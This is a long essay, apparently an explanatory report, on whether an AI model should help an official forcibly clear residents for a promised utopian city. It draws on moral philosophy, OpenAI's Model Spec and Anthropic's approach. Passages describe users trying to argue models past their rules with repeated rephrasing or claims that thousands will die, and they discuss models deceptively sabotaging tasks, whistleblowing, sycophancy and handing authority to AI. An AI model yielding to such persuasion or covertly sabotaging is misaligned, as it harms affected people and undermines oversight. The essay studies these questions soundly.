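*A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (Huemer, 2009) raises the related problem that two acts can each be wrong even though doing both is permissible. Suppose one project costs every northerner a year of life and gives every southerner two, and a second project does the reverse. Each project alone harms some people for the greater benefit of others, but together they leave everyone a year better off. Consequentialists can explain this easily because only the total matters to them. A defender of constraints would have to judge the two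 projects as a package, much as taxpayers accept a tax that pays for somebody else's school because other taxes pay for their own hospital. The clearance plan includes no second project to benefit the people it harms.

### A threshold and a promise without limit

Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but few people will go that far. If torturing one innocent person were the only way to find a hidden nuclear bomb that would kill a million, many would think it absurd for a moral theory to forbid it. Threshold deontology is the usual compromise. It holds that breaking a moral constraint is wrong, even when it would do more good than harm, until the good at stake reaches a certain threshold. From then on, consequences decide. If the threshold is a thousand lives, one may not torture an innocent person to save two people, but may do so to save a thousand.

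T may be a fixed amount or may rise with the seriousness of the wrong. Suppose T for forced removal is a hundred times the harm. The clearance plan does 200,000 life-years of harm, so T is 20 million life-years. A city worth 2 million life-years falls far short of that, even if the plan is certain to succeed.

Critics ask why the threshold T should be a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc", a patch on a theory that would otherwise face devastating counterexamples. Cook, in a thesis defending the view, replies that it is still deontological because constraints keep their primacy. The exact number seems the lesser problem, since legislators have no deep reason to set a speed limit at 50 rather than 52, yet drivers can still go too fast. Alexander's stranger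 objection is that a threshold would permit a rescuer who is one life short of it to pull another person into danger and then kill an innocent person to save them all.

The adviser can do the same without putting anyone in danger, by adding a few districts to the drawing. Utopias pose a special difficulty for thresholds because a promise puts no limit on G. In the bomb case the facts limit G, because a city has only so many people in it. With a promise, enough future people will take the total past any finite T, however little each of them gains. The trillion-person civilisation is worth a trillion life-years, which is 50,000 times the threshold. It would still exceed T if T were a thousand times higher, and making T infinite returns us to Kant's position.

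One fix is to discount the promise by its probability. The trillion-person plan then breaks even at a chance of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 5 million. This threshold is a hundred times stricter, but the user can cancel the improvement by promising a hundred trillion life-years. Discounting would work by itself only if every tenfold increase in the promise made it at least ten times less likely to come true. Larger promises need more things to go right, but nobody has shown that the odds fall that fast.

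A stronger version would require a high probability, say 90%, before any benefit could justify breaking a constraint. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, warns that ignoring remote possibilities is a serious problem for rational choice, partly because the results depend on how one divides the possibilities up. If a 10% danger is divided into a thousand scenarios, each may be too unlikely to count. The 90% rule avoids this problem if it applies to the plan's total chance of success. It can also give weight to an 80% chance while holding that it isn't enough to justify breaking a constraint, just as a court can accept that a defendant is probably guilty and still refuse to punish them. One objection to the rule is that it would forbid harming one person for an even chance of saving a million.

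Another repair is to count only imminent disasters. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows a "supreme emergency" to override the rights of innocent people, but only if the danger is both close and horrifying. Walzer thought that Britain might have had this excuse for bombing German cities when it stood alone against Hitler, but not later, when it had other ways to win. Closeness matters because it leaves no time for a milder route, but the adviser has twenty years to find one.

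An emergency can excuse a harm only if the harm helps in time. The adviser will reply that poverty is killing people this week, which may be true, but the city won't save them. The rule works less well for slow catastrophes such as climate change, because it may be too late to act once the danger is imminent.

The remaining repair lets people break a constraint to avert a catastrophe, but never to add happiness. It gives no weight to the trillion happy lives, but still counts relief from poverty. A determined user can present the loss of those happy lives as a catastrophe to avert by saying that humanity will die out without the plan. Most of what makes extinction so bad in Bostrom's calculation is the loss of future happiness, so the repair has to exclude that too and count only people who would actually suffer or die. If 8 billion people each have forty years left, the most that anyone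 can promise to save is 320 billion life-years. That limit is still high enough that, with T at 20 million, a 1 in 16,000 chance of preventing extinction would justify clearing the site.

The three repairs therefore work much better together. A plan that met all three would be very likely to avert a great and imminent disaster, and nobody would call it utopian.

Even past the threshold, the planners may still be guilty of a wrong. In a 1973 essay on "dirty hands", Walzer described a politician who believes that torture is wrong but orders the torture of a captured rebel to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thought that the order could be right and the politician still guilty of a moral crime. A good politician would know this and would not treat the order as merely a sound decision with regrettable effects. People who miss a dinner they promised to attend because they are taking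 a stranger to hospital still owe an apology, and perhaps the price of the meal, although some philosophers find it incoherent to call an act both justified and wrong. If the province were ever justified in forcing the residents out, it would still owe them at least new homes and a public account of what it had done. The adviser plans to give them neither, and does not seem to think there is anything to make amends for.

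### Popper on blueprints and force

Thresholds take the promised world at face value and ask whether it is good enough. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that aiming at such a world was itself the danger. Popper (1948), in *Utopia and Violence*, first given as a lecture in Brussels two years after the Second World War, tried to show how kindly people with a plan for an ideal society end up using force. The argument goes roughly as follows:

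1. An act is rational if it is a good means to some end, so a political act must have an end too.
2. It seems to follow that people must first agree on the ultimate end of politics, and draw a blueprint of the ideal society and of the road to it. Popper calls this Utopianism.
3. Science cannot determine which ultimate end is best. Argument can help, but it will not bring everyone round.
4. Supporters of rival blueprints therefore differ much as religions do. Each group needs a settled aim before it can act, so it must win the others over or crush them.
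5. The road is long, and ideas change along the way. If the aim changes with them, earlier sacrifices may prove to have led in the wrong direction.
6. To keep the aim fixed, the planners resort to propaganda, silence their critics and destroy the opposition. However kind their intentions, the result is a tyranny.

Step 4 is the weakest. Parties with incompatible ideals share parliaments, bargain, and take turns in office without crushing one another. The argument is more convincing about planners who let nobody revise the aim. Popper did not think every large ideal ends in violence. He pointed out that people had once dismissed civil peace under institutions that were not tyrannical as impossible, and he hoped for an international court and police force.

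Step 5 describes the adviser's position well, because any government in the next twenty years could abandon the city. The most effective way to prevent that is to weaken elections, courts and newspapers so that later governments don't change their minds. A planner who began with 40,000 evictions would then have a reason to take rights away from everyone else.

Popper proposed that people work to remove "concrete evils" instead of pursuing abstract goods. Poverty was one of his main examples, so he shared the adviser's stated aim, but he wanted to fight it directly, for instance by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income. He thought people could agree much more easily about evils than about an ideal society, because those who suffer from evils can describe them and nobody has lived in the ideal society. Popper's test of reasonableness uses two rules from the courts, that both sides must be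 heard and that no one may be judge in their own case, and the adviser breaks both.

Popper also wrote that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". He added that neither a greater promised happiness nor a larger number of generations to enjoy it improves the case for such a sacrifice. All generations pass away, so if the present one may suffer for the next, the next may suffer for the one after that, and the happiness may never arrive for anybody. This is a more direct reply to the trillion-person argument than any threshold. It still allows some sacrifices for the future. Popper held that future people have an equal right to consideration, and a generation that taxes itself to build sea walls takes on that burden by choice.

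The usual objection is that some of the greatest reforms needed large visions. In 1824 the British campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick demanded the immediate abolition of slavery in the colonies, when leading abolitionists favoured gradual improvement. To many people at the time, a world without slavery seemed as remote as the automated city does now. Popper could say that abolition fits his view, because slavery was a concrete evil that the enslaved could describe. But the people in power did not listen to them, and many free people needed a vision of human equality to see slavery as an evil at all. Reformers who work only on evils that everyone already recognises may neglect the worst ones.

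The objection succeeds against Popper's formula, but it gives little support to the clearance plan. Heyrick wanted to stop one group from violating the rights of another. If abolition cost slave owners money, they lost something they had no right to. The residents of the site, by contrast, are not oppressing anyone. People can also hold a large vision without fixing every step in advance or forcing it on those in the way. The anthropologist James C. Scott argues that large state schemes tend to go wrong by doing these things.

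### Herzen and Berlin on the living

A century before Popper, the Russian writer Alexander Herzen asked for whose sake the living were supposed to suffer. Herzen was a radical himself, and the New York Review of Books recounts that he was twice exiled for "dangerous" ideas. He wrote *From the Other Shore* in the years around the failed revolutions of 1848. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, a speaker asks whether people alive today should be caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a roof, supporting a floor for others to dance on some day. The speaker says that "a goal which is infinitely remote is no goal", and that workers should at least have their wages or some pleasure in the work.

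The passage comes from a dialogue, and the speaker is objecting to more than cruelty. The speaker thinks that each life must have its worth in its own time because nothing lasts. Taken strictly, that would make it foolish to plant an oak. The remark about wages suggests a more moderate reading, on which people may work for a distant future if they also get something from it now, which the residents would not.

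The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who did much to make Herzen known in English, drew the harder conclusion from this passage that we can be sure only of the sacrifice, while the ideal remains unrealised. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (2014), published after his death, he returned to the old excuse that nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and wrote that in the end "the passionate idealists forget the omelette, and just go on breaking ...".

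That historical claim needs evidence. Berlin's philosophical reason is that good things conflict, so people cannot have all of them even in theory. If he is right, a user who promises a perfect society is promising something impossible, however good the plan. But this does not refute the adviser's more modest promise of a city with free housing and energy, which is not a perfect society.

Berlin also noted, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that once people agree on ends, only technical questions remain, which "experts or machines" can settle. The adviser presents the clearance as a technical problem of routes, lorries and dates. But the residents have not agreed to the end it serves, so whether to clear the site is still a political question. An assistant that began with the timetable would be treating that question as closed.

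### Firm rules for people who care about results

A person can arrive at firm rules without believing in inviolable rights. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the utilitarian R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. People think at the critical level when they have time and good information, and they use it to work out which principles would do the most good if people accepted them. They think at the intuitive level in everyday life, when they follow those principles without recalculating. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could think critically all the time. Human beings lack that knowledge and impartiality, and those who try to reason like an archangel will often talk themselves into what suits them.

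In the clearance example, each failed plan loses 200,000 life-years and each success brings a net gain of 1.8 million. If officials approve every plan that looks as promising as the adviser's, and fewer than one in ten of those succeed, a flat ban on forced clearance will do more good than case-by-case judgement, even though it will block a few plans that would have worked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, explained in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) why human judgement might be so unreliable in these cases. He argued that people evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. He called this running on "corrupted hardware". The corrupted judgement feels like plain fact, so people cannot correct for it through introspection. His remedy is the absurd-sounding rule that, for the good of the group, people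 should never cheat their way into power, even if the group would gain from it. Anyone who follows this rule is still a consequentialist, but takes their own unreliability into account.

If a philosopher stipulates that killing one person is certain to save five, Yudkowsky suggests replying that no human can be that certain. He admits that this seems like a dodge, since people can be forced to make such choices. For example, punishing the guilty under any legal system means accepting that some innocent people will go to jail.

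Rules of this kind have a weakness that constraints do not. If one plan in a million really led to a trillion life-years, approving them all would gain a million life-years per plan on average, five times the number lost in each clearance, and the ban would look like a mistake. An inflated promise can therefore count against the rule itself, just as it can in a single decision. Hare's answer was to choose rules for the situations people are likely to meet, rather than for fantastic ones. That is sensible, but a user who promises a utopia will insist that their situation is the fantastic one.

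The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on deontology adds older objections. Following a rule when breaking it would do more good looks like superstition, and if people may break the rule in those cases, it is no longer firm. Hare and Yudkowsky can reply that it is hard to tell which cases those are. They have less to say to the residents, who think the province would wrong them even if it made no mistake. On Hare and Yudkowsky's account, the province should leave the residents alone because officials make mistakes.

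Yudkowsky exempted a well-designed AI from his rule. He thought that corruption by power is a specific biological adaptation that would not appear in an AI's code by itself. He would not be alarmed if such an AI sacrificed one person to save five, although he expected it to find a better option. He noted that a single AI among humans raises other issues, such as what people would learn from its example.

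The exemption covers an AI that makes well-calibrated estimates. Today's assistants did not evolve in tribes, but they might have picked up self-deception from the human writing they learned from, and a habit of agreeing with users from being trained partly on people's approval. Nobody can rule this out by reading the code, because no programmer wrote those tendencies into it.

An assistant might have no bias of its own, since it would not live in the city or win an election by building it. But everything it knows about the site comes from the adviser, who might do both and has already left out the probability of success, so even an unbiased calculation would give a biased answer. If the assistant helps, the adviser and the provincial government gain power over 40,000 people, and their judgment is subject to the human biases Yudkowsky warned about. His rule was meant for them, and an assistant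 that suspended it because its own motives were good would be helping them avoid it.

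## Who decides: fixed rules, the assistant's judgement or the user

An assistant has to rely on somebody's judgement about the plan, even if it distrusts the adviser's. It could follow limits that its developer wrote in advance, trust its own sense of right and wrong, or leave the decision to the adviser. It could also ask whether the province reached its decision through a legitimate process, one that is lawful, open to challenge and answerable to the people it affects. People who agree about the clearance plan can disagree about which of these approaches is right. Someone might think the plan monstrous and still not want a company's software to decide what an elected government may do.

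### The developer, the assistant and the user

People who write limits in advance have time, colleagues and critics, and no adviser is pressing them for a quick answer. During a conversation, the assistant has little to go on except what the adviser has typed, and the adviser can start again whenever an argument fails. If each new version had an independent 1% chance of persuading an assistant that judged every plan on its merits, an adviser who tried a hundred versions would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A fixed limit gives the adviser fewer openings for persuasion, because the assistant only has to recognise a forced removal, not decide whether this one is justified.

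A fixed rule against a harmful act can also block a helpful one that looks similar. Suppose a dam above the site is about to burst and some residents refuse to leave. Officials would need the same timetable, road closures and lorries to evacuate them as for the clearance, so a flat ban on planning forced removals would stop the assistant from helping to save them. The developer could add an exception for emergencies, but the adviser would then call poverty an emergency, and the assistant would have to judge whether it was one.

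An assistant with good judgement would handle both cases, because it would understand that the evacuation protects the people it moves and the clearance does not. It could also recognise a harm that no rule covers, or notice that routine requests for a lorry timetable, a list of addresses and a letter to the electricity company added up to an eviction. Governments have needed clerks to organise mass removals, and clerks can refuse, delay or warn a neighbour. If software without judgement does their work, that obstacle is gone. But good judgement is hard to verify from outside, and any blind spot an assistant has is present in all its conversations.

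Defenders of the user's freedom point out that the adviser is an adult who knows the province, while the assistant has never seen it. They also worry that a handful of companies make the assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, and that a company that decided which political projects deserved help would have great influence over public life. Respectable opinion can also be wrong. An assistant trained on the writing of 1824 might have steered Elizabeth Heyrick towards the gradual abolition that leading campaigners preferred. This is a strong argument for letting people explore and defend any idea, but a much weaker one for helping with the removals, because the adviser's freedom does not include deciding how 40,000 other people live.

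### How OpenAI ranks instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version dated October 27, 2025, gives the developer, the user and the model each a share of the decision by assigning every instruction a level of authority:

1. Root rules come only from the Model Spec itself. Nobody can override them in a conversation, and even OpenAI cannot do so through a system message, an instruction that it adds to the conversation.
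2. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer instructions come from people who build applications on OpenAI's models.
4. User instructions come from whoever is typing.
5. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing.

Higher-level instructions override lower-level ones, and at the same level a later instruction replaces an earlier one. Web pages, quoted documents and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. An adviser who built an application for the provincial government would become a developer rather than a user and could change more of the model's defaults, but the root rules would still apply.

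OpenAI also commits to what it calls red lines, which cover every use of its models. The models should never facilitate grave harms such as genocide, crimes against humanity, torture, forced labour, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. OpenAI also says that humanity should stay in control of AI, and that it will not allow anyone to use its models for undermining human autonomy, "eroding participation in civic processes", or targeted or large-scale manipulation and exclusion.

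None of these commitments has an exception for a large enough benefit, so it makes no difference whether the adviser promises to help 2 million people or a trillion. Whether the clearance plan violates them is less obvious. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, counts the forcible transfer of a population as a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and lawyers could disagree about whether clearing one site for a city is such an attack. The refusal of any appeal is a clearer case, because it shuts 40,000 people out of the civic process that decides where they live.

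Even if the adviser persuaded the provincial assembly to legalise the clearance, the red lines would still apply, because OpenAI tells the model to work within local law only in ways consistent with them.

### When a user says that thousands will die

The adviser could also argue that the rules, properly understood, permit the clearance. OpenAI anticipated this in 2025 with a root rule that nothing at a lower level may influence how the model interprets rules at a higher level. This covers bare commands to ignore earlier instructions, moral arguments such as "if you don't do this, 1000s of people will die", clever reinterpretations of the Model Spec, and attempts to make the model play a different character. It also covers the model's own earlier messages, so the adviser cannot use a concession from early in a conversation to change how the model interprets a root rule later.

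The model may still think about hard trade-offs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and wants only a yes or a no. The right answer is yes. So the model can accept that preventing a catastrophe sometimes justifies a small wrong, and it could discuss the implications of that principle with the adviser. But the adviser cannot override a root rule by getting the model to agree with the principle.

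In another example, a user asks why the model will not write erotica. The model may explain that OpenAI's policy forbids it, add that the company has discussed changing the policy, and offer other help. OpenAI marks it as a violation when the model tells the user that they have made a really good case and then complies. A user who thinks a rule is wrong can try to get OpenAI to change it for everyone, but should not be able to persuade the model to make an exception for them.

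Sometimes the claim that thousands of people will die is true. The rule treats an honest user and a liar alike, so if the claim is true and the forbidden help would have worked, people will die because the model refused. OpenAI can reply that the model usually can't tell the two apart, and that anyone can type the claim. A person with real evidence of a disaster can usually take it to someone who can check it, such as a doctor, a court or the police. That reply works well in the case of the adviser, who has twenty years to find such people, but it is much weaker in an emergency where nobody else can help in time.

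### Whose goal is the good of humanity?

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company does not want its models to autonomously pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Models should instead follow the chain of command, the ranking of instructions described above, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

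If an assistant's own goal were the good of humanity, the adviser would only have to convince it that the city served that goal to get its help. The assistant might then look for ways to speed up the clearance without being asked.

The same policy limits how a model can oppose the plan. OpenAI forbids it to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, such as by whistleblowing. It can openly refuse to book the lorries, but it must not deliberately book them for the wrong day or send the plan to a newspaper. OpenAI itself may refer a case to law enforcement, after human review, if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Although the residents might well prefer a leak, the model has little information beyond what the user has provided. If it exposed every plan that looked wicked, it would also ruin innocent people on the basis of forged documents.

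The policy protects the residents less than it seems to. The 2025 text allows the model to act directly for humanity's benefit if someone explicitly instructs it to, and the adviser can give that instruction in one sentence. After that, only the firm limits protect the residents. OpenAI also can't avoid moral judgement altogether, since a ban on helping with persecution is itself a moral position. It can claim at most that it takes such positions sparingly and in public.

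### A business plan for a tobacco company

OpenAI's rules also protect the assistant's freedom to think. In 2025, OpenAI told its model never to refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it, and not to avoid topics in a way that, "if repeated at scale", may shut some viewpoints out of public life. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write it and note that the industry faces heavy regulation, without first presenting the user with ethical questions. OpenAI used the example again in March 2026 to explain what it means by "non-judgemental".

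A lifelong smoker loses about ten years of life on average, so 20,000 of them lose as many life-years as the clearance plan would take from all 40,000 residents. A successful cigarette company could easily do more damage than that. If the size of the harm determined when a model should help, it would have good reason to refuse the tobacco company. The cases differ because selling cigarettes is legal and smokers choose to buy them, although addiction makes their later choices less free and other people breathe the smoke. The residents get no choice. OpenAI's rules therefore depend more on law and consent than on the number of people hurt.

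The freedom extends to arguments in favour of terrible people. If a user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write about things like industrialisation, while noting that the regime killed millions. On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should by default set out the considerations without taking a side. But if a user asks whether genocide is justified, or whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly answer that these are wrong because they violate fundamental human rights. The adviser could get a strong case for the city from such a model. If the adviser also asked whether the clearance was right, the model would have to decide whether to treat forced removal without compensation or appeal as clearly wrong, like slavery, or as a question on which it shouldn't take a side, like euthanasia. Such removal violates human rights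 law under the UN guidelines on evictions, which is a good reason for the model to say plainly that it is wrong.

### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, while care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Both values cover the residents, although they never take part in the conversation.

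The value of minimising harm concerns what the model itself does, within firm boundaries. It does not require the model to minimise total harm in the world, as the adviser might assume when arguing that the clearance would minimise the harm of poverty.

Mowshowitz worked from a comparison of the two versions and found the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. But some of the changes matter for plans like the adviser's.

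| Subject | October 2025 text | October 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines | No help with mass violence, persecution, mass surveillance or undermining human autonomy | Unchanged, according to Mowshowitz |
| Levels of authority | Root, system, developer, user, guideline | Fundamentally unchanged |
| A user's moral arguments | Must not affect how the model reads higher rules | Probably the same, since this rule is part of the chain of command |
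| Main purpose of root rules | Preventing catastrophe, physical harm, lawbreaking and damage to the chain of command | Less emphasis on physical harm and the chain of command, more on privacy and law |
| Control of side effects | Root rule | User-level rule, which a user can explicitly override |
| The good of humanity | The model must not act for it directly unless instructed | The model should not privately decide "what future society should choose" |
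| Contested opinions | Objective by default, but argues a side on request | The same, according to Constantin |

The warning about future society is the change most relevant to utopian plans. OpenAI writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that a model that makes choices about society's future undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. The warning is addressed to models, so it does not stop an adviser from choosing a future for other people. But a model may not act on the trillion-person argument, even if it finds the argument convincing. The revision also bars the model from evading a prohibition through delegation or indirect action. If it may not send the eviction notices itself, it may not have another AI agent send them.

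The change to the rule on side effects is less reassuring. In 2025 a root rule required the model to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption, including to people who are not users. Now a user can explicitly set that rule aside. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no practical difference. The red lines should still cover anything as severe as the clearance, though people in the path of a lawful but careless road scheme have more reason to worry.

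A rule also protects people only if the model follows it, and Constantin notes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. OpenAI gave several reasons in March. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. A request to evict 40,000 people for the sake of a trillion is probably such a situation.

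### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic, which makes Claude, also sets a few hard constraints that no user can unlock. Beyond those, Anthropic tries to explain to Claude which values it should hold and why, and relies on Claude to weigh them case by case. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the gap.

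Both companies want their models to use judgement, but about different things. OpenAI announced the revision by saying that it wants models to "exercise good judgment" where their instructions are silent. It mainly wants its model to work out what the user intends, including what the user might think on reflection. Anthropic also wants Claude to work out what is right. Suppose an official asked for help with a lawful but stingy resettlement that paid people half of what their land was worth. A model that followed the Model Spec would probably point out the hardship and the risk of lawsuits, then respect the official's decision. Claude might end up doing the same, but it would have to consider how badly the residents would suffer before deciding how far to help.

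Explaining values to a model is most useful in cases that nobody foresaw. A model taught only that it must not assist persecution may miss a new form of it, whereas one also taught why persecution is wrong has a better chance of spotting it. But outsiders find it harder to predict what the second model will do, or to show afterwards that it did wrong. If residents learned that OpenAI's model had drafted their eviction notices, they could point to a published rule. Anthropic could answer a similar complaint by saying that Claude had weighed the matter and that reasonable people might differ. A model that weighs reasons may also be open to persuasion by a skilful user, and only experiments can show how much that matters.

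### Easy examples and the love of humanity

Mowshowitz would like OpenAI to put more weight on character. He calls the old Model Spec a solid document with many strong details, but points out that the five values often conflict. His main new criticism is that, in many of the added examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases.

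This criticism seems right, and OpenAI's account of its method supports it. In March, OpenAI wrote that its examples often use hard prompts near important decision boundaries, and compared its approach to a constitution that needs case law to settle messy cases. Appeal courts spend their time on hard cases because few people appeal against an obvious result. An example about paying people half price for their land would teach a model more than another example about genocide.

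Mowshowitz also objects that OpenAI removed or reduced its instructions for the model to be kind, be curious and love humanity, and described the change as retiring style guidance. He does not think loving humanity is a style, and he would have moved it up the hierarchy. A model that loved people might well be quicker to see the residents as more than an obstacle. But the adviser also appeals to love of humanity, and can point to 2 million poor people or a trillion future ones. A model that loves everyone still needs a way to decide whether the 40,000 should suffer for the benefit of the rest, and a rule provides one.

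OpenAI also defends rules more generally, arguing that intelligence can often replace detailed instructions in mathematics, where there is a right answer, but cannot by itself determine which trade-offs to make when people disagree about values. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would make all the decisions about which requests to refuse, and people would have no way to debate them. With published rules, users can tell whether a refusal is a mistake or a policy, researchers can test whether models comply, and the company has to make any changes openly. OpenAI concedes that rules will never cover everything, and that as models act more independently, people will depend more on the models' dispositions, such as a tendency to avoid bad surprises.

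The defence is most convincing for grave harms, where people largely agree and one wrong exception could ruin thousands of lives, and least convincing for smaller harms, which are too numerous to list. The two companies agree on this more than the contrast between rules and character suggests, since both fix the limits on the worst acts and leave the model some discretion over the rest.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

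In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of the same question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view say that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. They argue that, similarly, if an AI had proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, not to put it in charge. Mills also described an Anthropic product slide from several years earlier, which emerged in litigation and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box".

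The slide is poor evidence of what Anthropic wants now, but the argument deserves an answer because accepting it would also mean giving up self-determination for a utopian payoff. Its weak point is the step from driving to governing. Almost everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so we can judge who drives best by counting crashes. No similar count can settle who should live on a piece of land, because the people concerned disagree about what a good result would be.

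Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

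Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy and said that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He distinguished between letting an AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

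The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. According to Mills, he said in February that people will want to turn life-critical decisions over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. These statements are compatible if he meant decisions like braking a car, but harder to reconcile if life-critical decisions include where to send the police.

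Amodei's distinction between tasks and government also needs refining, because the same work can be both. A removal timetable is a task with a beginning and an end for the adviser, but an act of government for the residents. An assistant that completed every task officials gave it could end up doing most of the work of governing, even though nobody had chosen to let an AI govern.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that many people in the industry have stopped asking whether a handover would be good. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is a lecture he gave at Harvard, speaking for himself and not for the company. He said there that the industry's consensus rests on a shared intuition that the change is inevitable, not on agreement that it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Dewey's reply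 to Trotsky, that a law of history cannot show its outcome to be good, also applies here.

### Legitimate process

The residents have no part in the decision, whether the developer sets limits, the assistant judges or the adviser chooses. Defenders of legitimate process would have the assistant ask whether the people with the most to lose could object, and whether anyone had to answer them. It could ask this without knowing whether the city would work or which moral theory was true. Taxes, quarantine and properly conducted compulsory purchase would generally pass. The clearance plan fails because it allows no appeal. Speed is the only benefit the adviser claims for leaving the residents out, so Amodei's remark about legitimacy and efficiency applies to provincial governments as well as to machines.

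This answer also lets the assistant help by offering to draft the public notice, a schedule of hearings and a compensation scheme. The hearings might improve the project, since people who have lived on the site for years may know where it floods.

A lawful process can still be cruel. In 1924 Virginia passed a law that let the state sterilise people it considered unfit, in the hope of a healthier population. Officials gave Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, a hearing and a lawyer, and her case went all the way to the US Supreme Court, which ruled against her in 1927 by eight votes to one. Her lawyer was a former member of the institution's board and barely defended her. Anyone who checked only for a statute, a hearing and an appeal would have found all three. Legitimate process therefore needs some fixed limits, so that no vote or court can authorise the worst acts.

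The adviser can also lie about the process as well as the payoff, for example by saying that the assembly has approved the clearance and that judges have heard every objection. But laws and court rulings leave records, so an assistant with access to them can check these claims much more easily than a prediction that poverty will end in twenty years.

Under a dictatorship there may be no legitimate process to check, and an assistant that deferred to the authorities would side with the dictator. It makes more sense to demand legitimacy from those who want to use force. Someone who asks for help hiding a family from an unlawful eviction is not coercing anybody, and should not have to go through a formal process before getting help.

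The companies' own rulebooks do only moderately well by this standard. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens with the principle that no single person or institution should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and adopted some changes where they did not. OpenAI explained in March that anyone inside the company can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text. The adviser offers the residents nothing like this. But OpenAI still decides which criticisms to accept. If the residents disliked a rule that affected them, they could send the company feedback, but they could not vote it out.

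## Can anyone know that the promised future will arrive?

Whoever decides on the clearance plan needs some idea of how likely the city is to work. In the example, clearance breaks even at a 10% chance of success, and the adviser has offered no estimate. Nobody can calculate one from past plans, because there is no complete list of grand plans and their outcomes. But historians and economists have studied why several such plans failed and how one succeeded, and their findings suggest questions to ask the adviser.

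### Grain quotas in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 the Chinese government under Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to turn a poor farming country into an industrial and communist one within a few years. Mao hoped to overtake Britain in steel production, and according to a slogan of the time, three years of hard work would bring ten thousand years of happiness. If a year of happiness is as good as a year of hard work is bad, a 3 in 10,000 chance of success would have been enough to justify the effort.

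The Chinese government took control of all food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how farmers worked in collectives without wages, ate in communal kitchens, and could not store their own grain or move away. After each autumn harvest, officials took grain to feed the cities, pay for foreign machinery and fill the state's reserves.

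Estimates of how many people died of famine between 1959 and 1961 range from 16.5 million (Ansley Coale, 1981) to 45 million (Frank Dikötter, 2010). Judith Banister's 1987 estimate is 30 million. Even the lowest estimate is more than 400 times the number of people living on the adviser's site.

Harvests fell, but there was still enough food in the countryside to prevent mass starvation. Meng and colleagues calculate that in 1959, after the state had taken its share, rural China still had about 2,329 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they think people needed to stay alive. People starved because the food was unevenly spread. The government had set each region's quota in advance, using past harvests, and demanded a larger share from more productive regions. When harvests fell, it did not lower the quotas in time.

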